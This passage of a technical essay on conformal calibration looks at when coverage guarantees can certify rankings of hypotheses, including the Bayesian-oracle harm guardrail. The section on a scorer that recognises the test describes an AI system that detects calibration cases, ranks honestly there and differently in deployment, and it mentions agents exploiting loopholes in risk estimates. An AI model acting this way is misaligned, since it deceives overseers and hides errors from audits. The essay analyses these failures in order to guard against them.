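Observations are much easier to check than hypotheses, because measurement supplies the true outcome and calibration cases are plentiful. An analyst could therefore calibrate each hypothesis on its predictions. Every hypothesis implies a probability for the next observation, and the negative of that probability is a nonconformity score. Setting a separate threshold for each hypothesis gives each one prediction sets with 90% coverage, and the guarantee holds even if no hypothesis on the list is true.

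For the same reason, coverage can't rank the hypotheses. The table shows three rules for labelling sequences of digits, using Zhang and colleagues' likelihood and 100 calibration cases. It assumes that each rule is right equally often on new cases and that ties are broken at random.

| Rule | Calibration labels right | Coverage | Average labels per set | Likelihood relative to the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
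| True rule | 100 | 90% | 0.90 | 1 |
| Nearly right rule | 92 | 90% | 0.98 | 1 in 17 billion |
| Useless rule | 50 | 90% | 1.80 | 1 in 10⁶⁴ |

Average set size ranks the rules correctly here, but the gap between 0.90 and 0.98 is small, while the likelihood strongly favours the true rule. The true rule's average is below 1 because one set in ten is empty. Anyone with the 100 labels could compare the likelihoods or count the errors without a conformal step.

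Set size can also favour the wrong hypothesis. If the language model misapplies the true rule to 12 sequences in 100, the true rule's sets contain 1.17 labels on average, more than the nearly right rule's sets. The comparison then favours the rule that this model can use to make better predictions, even though it is not the true one.

Some hypotheses make identical predictions about observational data. Suppose nitrate and algae rise together in the river, either because nitrate feeds the algae or because dying algae release nitrate. If both quantities are Gaussian and linearly related, either hypothesis can reproduce their joint distribution exactly. The two then have the same likelihood and the same prediction sets on every sample, but they differ over what would happen if the authority removed nitrate from the river. Bengio makes the general point that even infinite observational data can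 be consistent with several causal models. An experiment could separate the hypotheses, but data collected after an intervention would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration samples, so the old thresholds wouldn't apply.

### Calibration in simulated worlds

The remaining option is to simulate problems with known answers, as with neural posterior estimators. The analyst draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates data under it, and records the probability that the ranking system gives to that hypothesis. After 999 such simulations, the conformal threshold gives sets of hypotheses with 90% coverage. The true hypothesis is always among the candidates because the analyst drew it from the prior.

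This coverage is again an average over the prior and holds only for worlds drawn the same way. In the earlier spill example, a farm (mean reading 5) and a factory (mean reading 7) are equally common sources, and readings from both have a standard deviation of 1. Even with the exact posterior, the conformal cut-off for 90% coverage keeps every source whose posterior probability is at least 36%.

A leaking sewer, which is not on the list, now produces readings with a mean of 5. The set contains only the farm for 76% of these spills, only the factory for 10%, and both sources for 14%. The set is never empty. Simulating more worlds wouldn't help, because none of them would contain a sewer.

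A different use of simulation can sometimes reveal that a hypothesis is missing. The analyst tests how well each source fits on its own, by comparing the real reading with readings simulated from that source alone, as in the tests that Tomaselli and colleagues describe. Suppose the sewer produces a reading of 9. The posterior gives the factory a probability of 99.8%, because the factory explains the reading much better than the farm does. But 9 is two standard deviations from the factory's mean, so a 90% test rejects the factory, and it rejects the farm too. The resulting set is empty, which shows that the list is incomplete. The posterior cannot reveal this because its probabilities must add up to one over the listed hypotheses, so it only compares them with each other.

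These tests don't depend on the prior. An opaque likelihood model can supply the test statistic, and a poor one only makes the tests weaker. But the analyst must be able to simulate data from every hypothesis. A sentence such as "the label is 1 if the digit sum is even" gives no error rate, so the analyst can't simulate labels from it, and most hypotheses in ordinary scientific prose leave out far more. False hypotheses that fit the data also survive, so the sewer with a mean of 5 would still be mistaken for the farm.

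### A scorer that recognises the test

If the scorer is a capable AI system, it could also recognise old or simulated problems as a test, rank hypotheses accurately during calibration, and rank them differently afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

If a new case is exchangeable with n calibration cases, no method can pick it out more than one time in n + 1. A scorer can recognise real cases more often than that only if they differ from the calibration cases, and then the coverage guarantee doesn't apply. If a system recognises a fifth of the real problems and leaves the true hypothesis out of the set each time, coverage on real problems falls from 90% to 72%, but measured coverage on held-out calibration problems would still be 90%.

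Realistic test problems might not be enough. LawZero describes research on a possible "training awareness" signal that doesn't depend on the data. Developers often use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and some add random noise when the finished network is running. A network that could detect these differences in its own processing would have a clue about its situation whatever the question. This is another reason to calibrate with the same settings used in deployment.

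A better safeguard is to choose the calibration cases after the system has answered. Suppose an institute puts 500 real questions to a system, records all the rankings, then picks 100 at random and pays for the experiments that settle them. The system can't have treated those 100 differently, because nobody had chosen them yet. They are exchangeable with the other 400, so the conformal guarantee holds for those 400 even if the system was deceptive. But the guarantee still allows errors. If the system misranks only the most important question, the audit has a 20% chance of including it, and one error in 500 barely changes the coverage.

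### A bound on harm that relies on the posterior

Some safety proposals need more from a ranking of hypotheses than a set that usually contains the truth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the action might be too likely to cause harm. The probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is true, which is unknown, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible given the data.

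The result holds because, in Bayesian updating, the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not increase on average as data arrive. By the same inequality that limits the betting capital in a conformal test martingale, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the true theory starts at 20% and δ is 5%, its posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1%. This holds even if the data depend on each other or drift, as long as the true theory describes how they do so.

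The guardrail sorts the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the kept list contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The true probability of harm is then no higher than the largest estimate on the list. (Here, α is a cut-off for plausibility, not an error rate.)

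In the example below, five theories each had a prior probability of 20%.

| Theory | Posterior | Its estimate of harm | Kept if α = 0.05 | Kept if α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% | yes | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 2% | yes | yes |
| C | 0.10 | 30% | yes | yes |
| D | 0.04 | 90% | no | yes |
| E | 0.01 | 5% | no | yes |

Averaging over the posterior gives a harm probability of about 8%. With α = 0.05, the bound is 30%, and the theorem gives about 75% confidence in it. Lowering α to 0.005 raises the confidence to about 97.5% but also raises the bound to 90%, so the guardrail would block almost any action with these estimates.

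The trade-off becomes much worse with more theories. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and an overly high reward causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above 1/1,024, and 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the posterior average. With large values, it usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

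A simpler result holds for independent draws from one distribution. Once there are enough data, the guardrail needs only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and estimated harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

### Which premises coverage can supply

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and conformal calibration can't add a missing theory. In the independent case, if the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it, and their estimates of harm may be far too low. Bengio's blog post suggests including every theory in the human literature, so that the system would miss only theories that people have missed too. That would shrink the problem, but a coverage figure would not show how much of it remained. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* makes a similar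 assumption, that at least one model the system can express is correct, and defends it on the grounds that programs and ordinary language can express every known scientific theory.

The bound also needs the posterior itself, which coverage doesn't check. Suppose two theories have equal priors and the data favour the harmless one by 20 to 1. The dangerous theory then has a posterior of nearly 5%, so a cautious guardrail keeps it on its list. If a second likelihood model multiplies every log likelihood by ten, the odds become about 10 trillion to 1, and the dangerous theory drops off the list at any practical α. Multiplying by ten preserves the order of the scores, so conformal sets calibrated on problems of this kind would be the same for both models. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem, and ask in particular how to stop an agent from finding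 loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

Finally, each theory needs a reliable estimate of harm. In one theory, the variable "harm" might mean that harm occurred, while in another it means that somebody recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so their relative probability stays the same. If the recording fails, the data favour the second theory. Conformal calibration would use the same records as its true answers, so it would repeat the mistake. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories on the list while the recording works. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first instance of tampering.

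Rare harms also require many calibration cases. To exclude anything at an error rate of one in a million, split conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 cases with known outcomes, and nobody has that many for catastrophes.

Coverage could help with one part of the problem, the gap between a network's posterior and the exact one. Bengio and colleagues note that a statement such as "the posterior probability is below 1%" has a definite answer once the prior and the data are fixed, even if nobody has worked it out. For small sets of theories, a computer can calculate the exact posterior, so an analyst could measure the network's error on many small problems and calibrate a margin that covers the error on 95% of them. The guardrail could then lower α by that margin. But the margin would apply only to problems like the small ones, and the system is meant for problems that are too large for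 an exact calculation. The accuracy result that Bengio and colleagues give has a similar limit. With enough training, the network rarely makes confident mistakes relative to the posterior on the queries that the system receives, but it may still make one on any particular query. They compare this to an established theory that fails when an experiment probes a new regime.

### Where certification can work

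The conditions for a useful guarantee are easier to meet when the same kind of question recurs. Suppose the river authority has 199 past spills with sources confirmed by inspectors, and a model ranks six possible sources for each new spill. A 90% conformal set is then a shortlist of places to inspect, and about nine in ten shortlists will include the true source if spills keep arising in the same way.

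Calibration gives spills from unlisted sources the worst possible score. If these are 4% of all spills, the shortlists must contain the source for about 94% of the others to reach 90% coverage overall. Inspectors can record "none of the listed sources" when they find nothing, and the authority will notice if the share of such records grows. Each inspection also adds a known answer, so the authority can keep checking coverage and adjust the threshold if the river changes.

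Large screening programmes are an even better fit, because their hypotheses all have the same form, such as "this compound binds to that protein". *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses genomics and drug discovery, where researchers screen thousands of candidates but can't follow up on all of them. Its method aims to report only prediction sets narrow enough to be useful, while controlling the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported sets that miss the truth. If a laboratory reports 50 sets at a rate of 10%, about five will be wrong on average. Ordinary 90% coverage applies to all candidates together, so the ones with narrow sets may be wrong more often. Like methods that limit the share of false discoveries, this one lets a laboratory act on an opaque model's output with a known average rate of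 wasted follow-ups.

Textbook science has some of the same advantages, because the calibration labels come from reference works. It is harder to judge whether each step follows from the ones before it, and Mo and colleagues use a combination of logical rules and neural models to do this. They report substantial agreement with experts (a Cohen's kappa above 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

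Acting on one certified list can undermine the guarantee for the next. If a laboratory tests only the compounds its model accepts and adds the results to the calibration set, the set gradually fills with such compounds and stops resembling the untested ones. The laboratory could avoid this by measuring a few randomly chosen compounds in every round, including ones the model rejects, and calibrating only on those.
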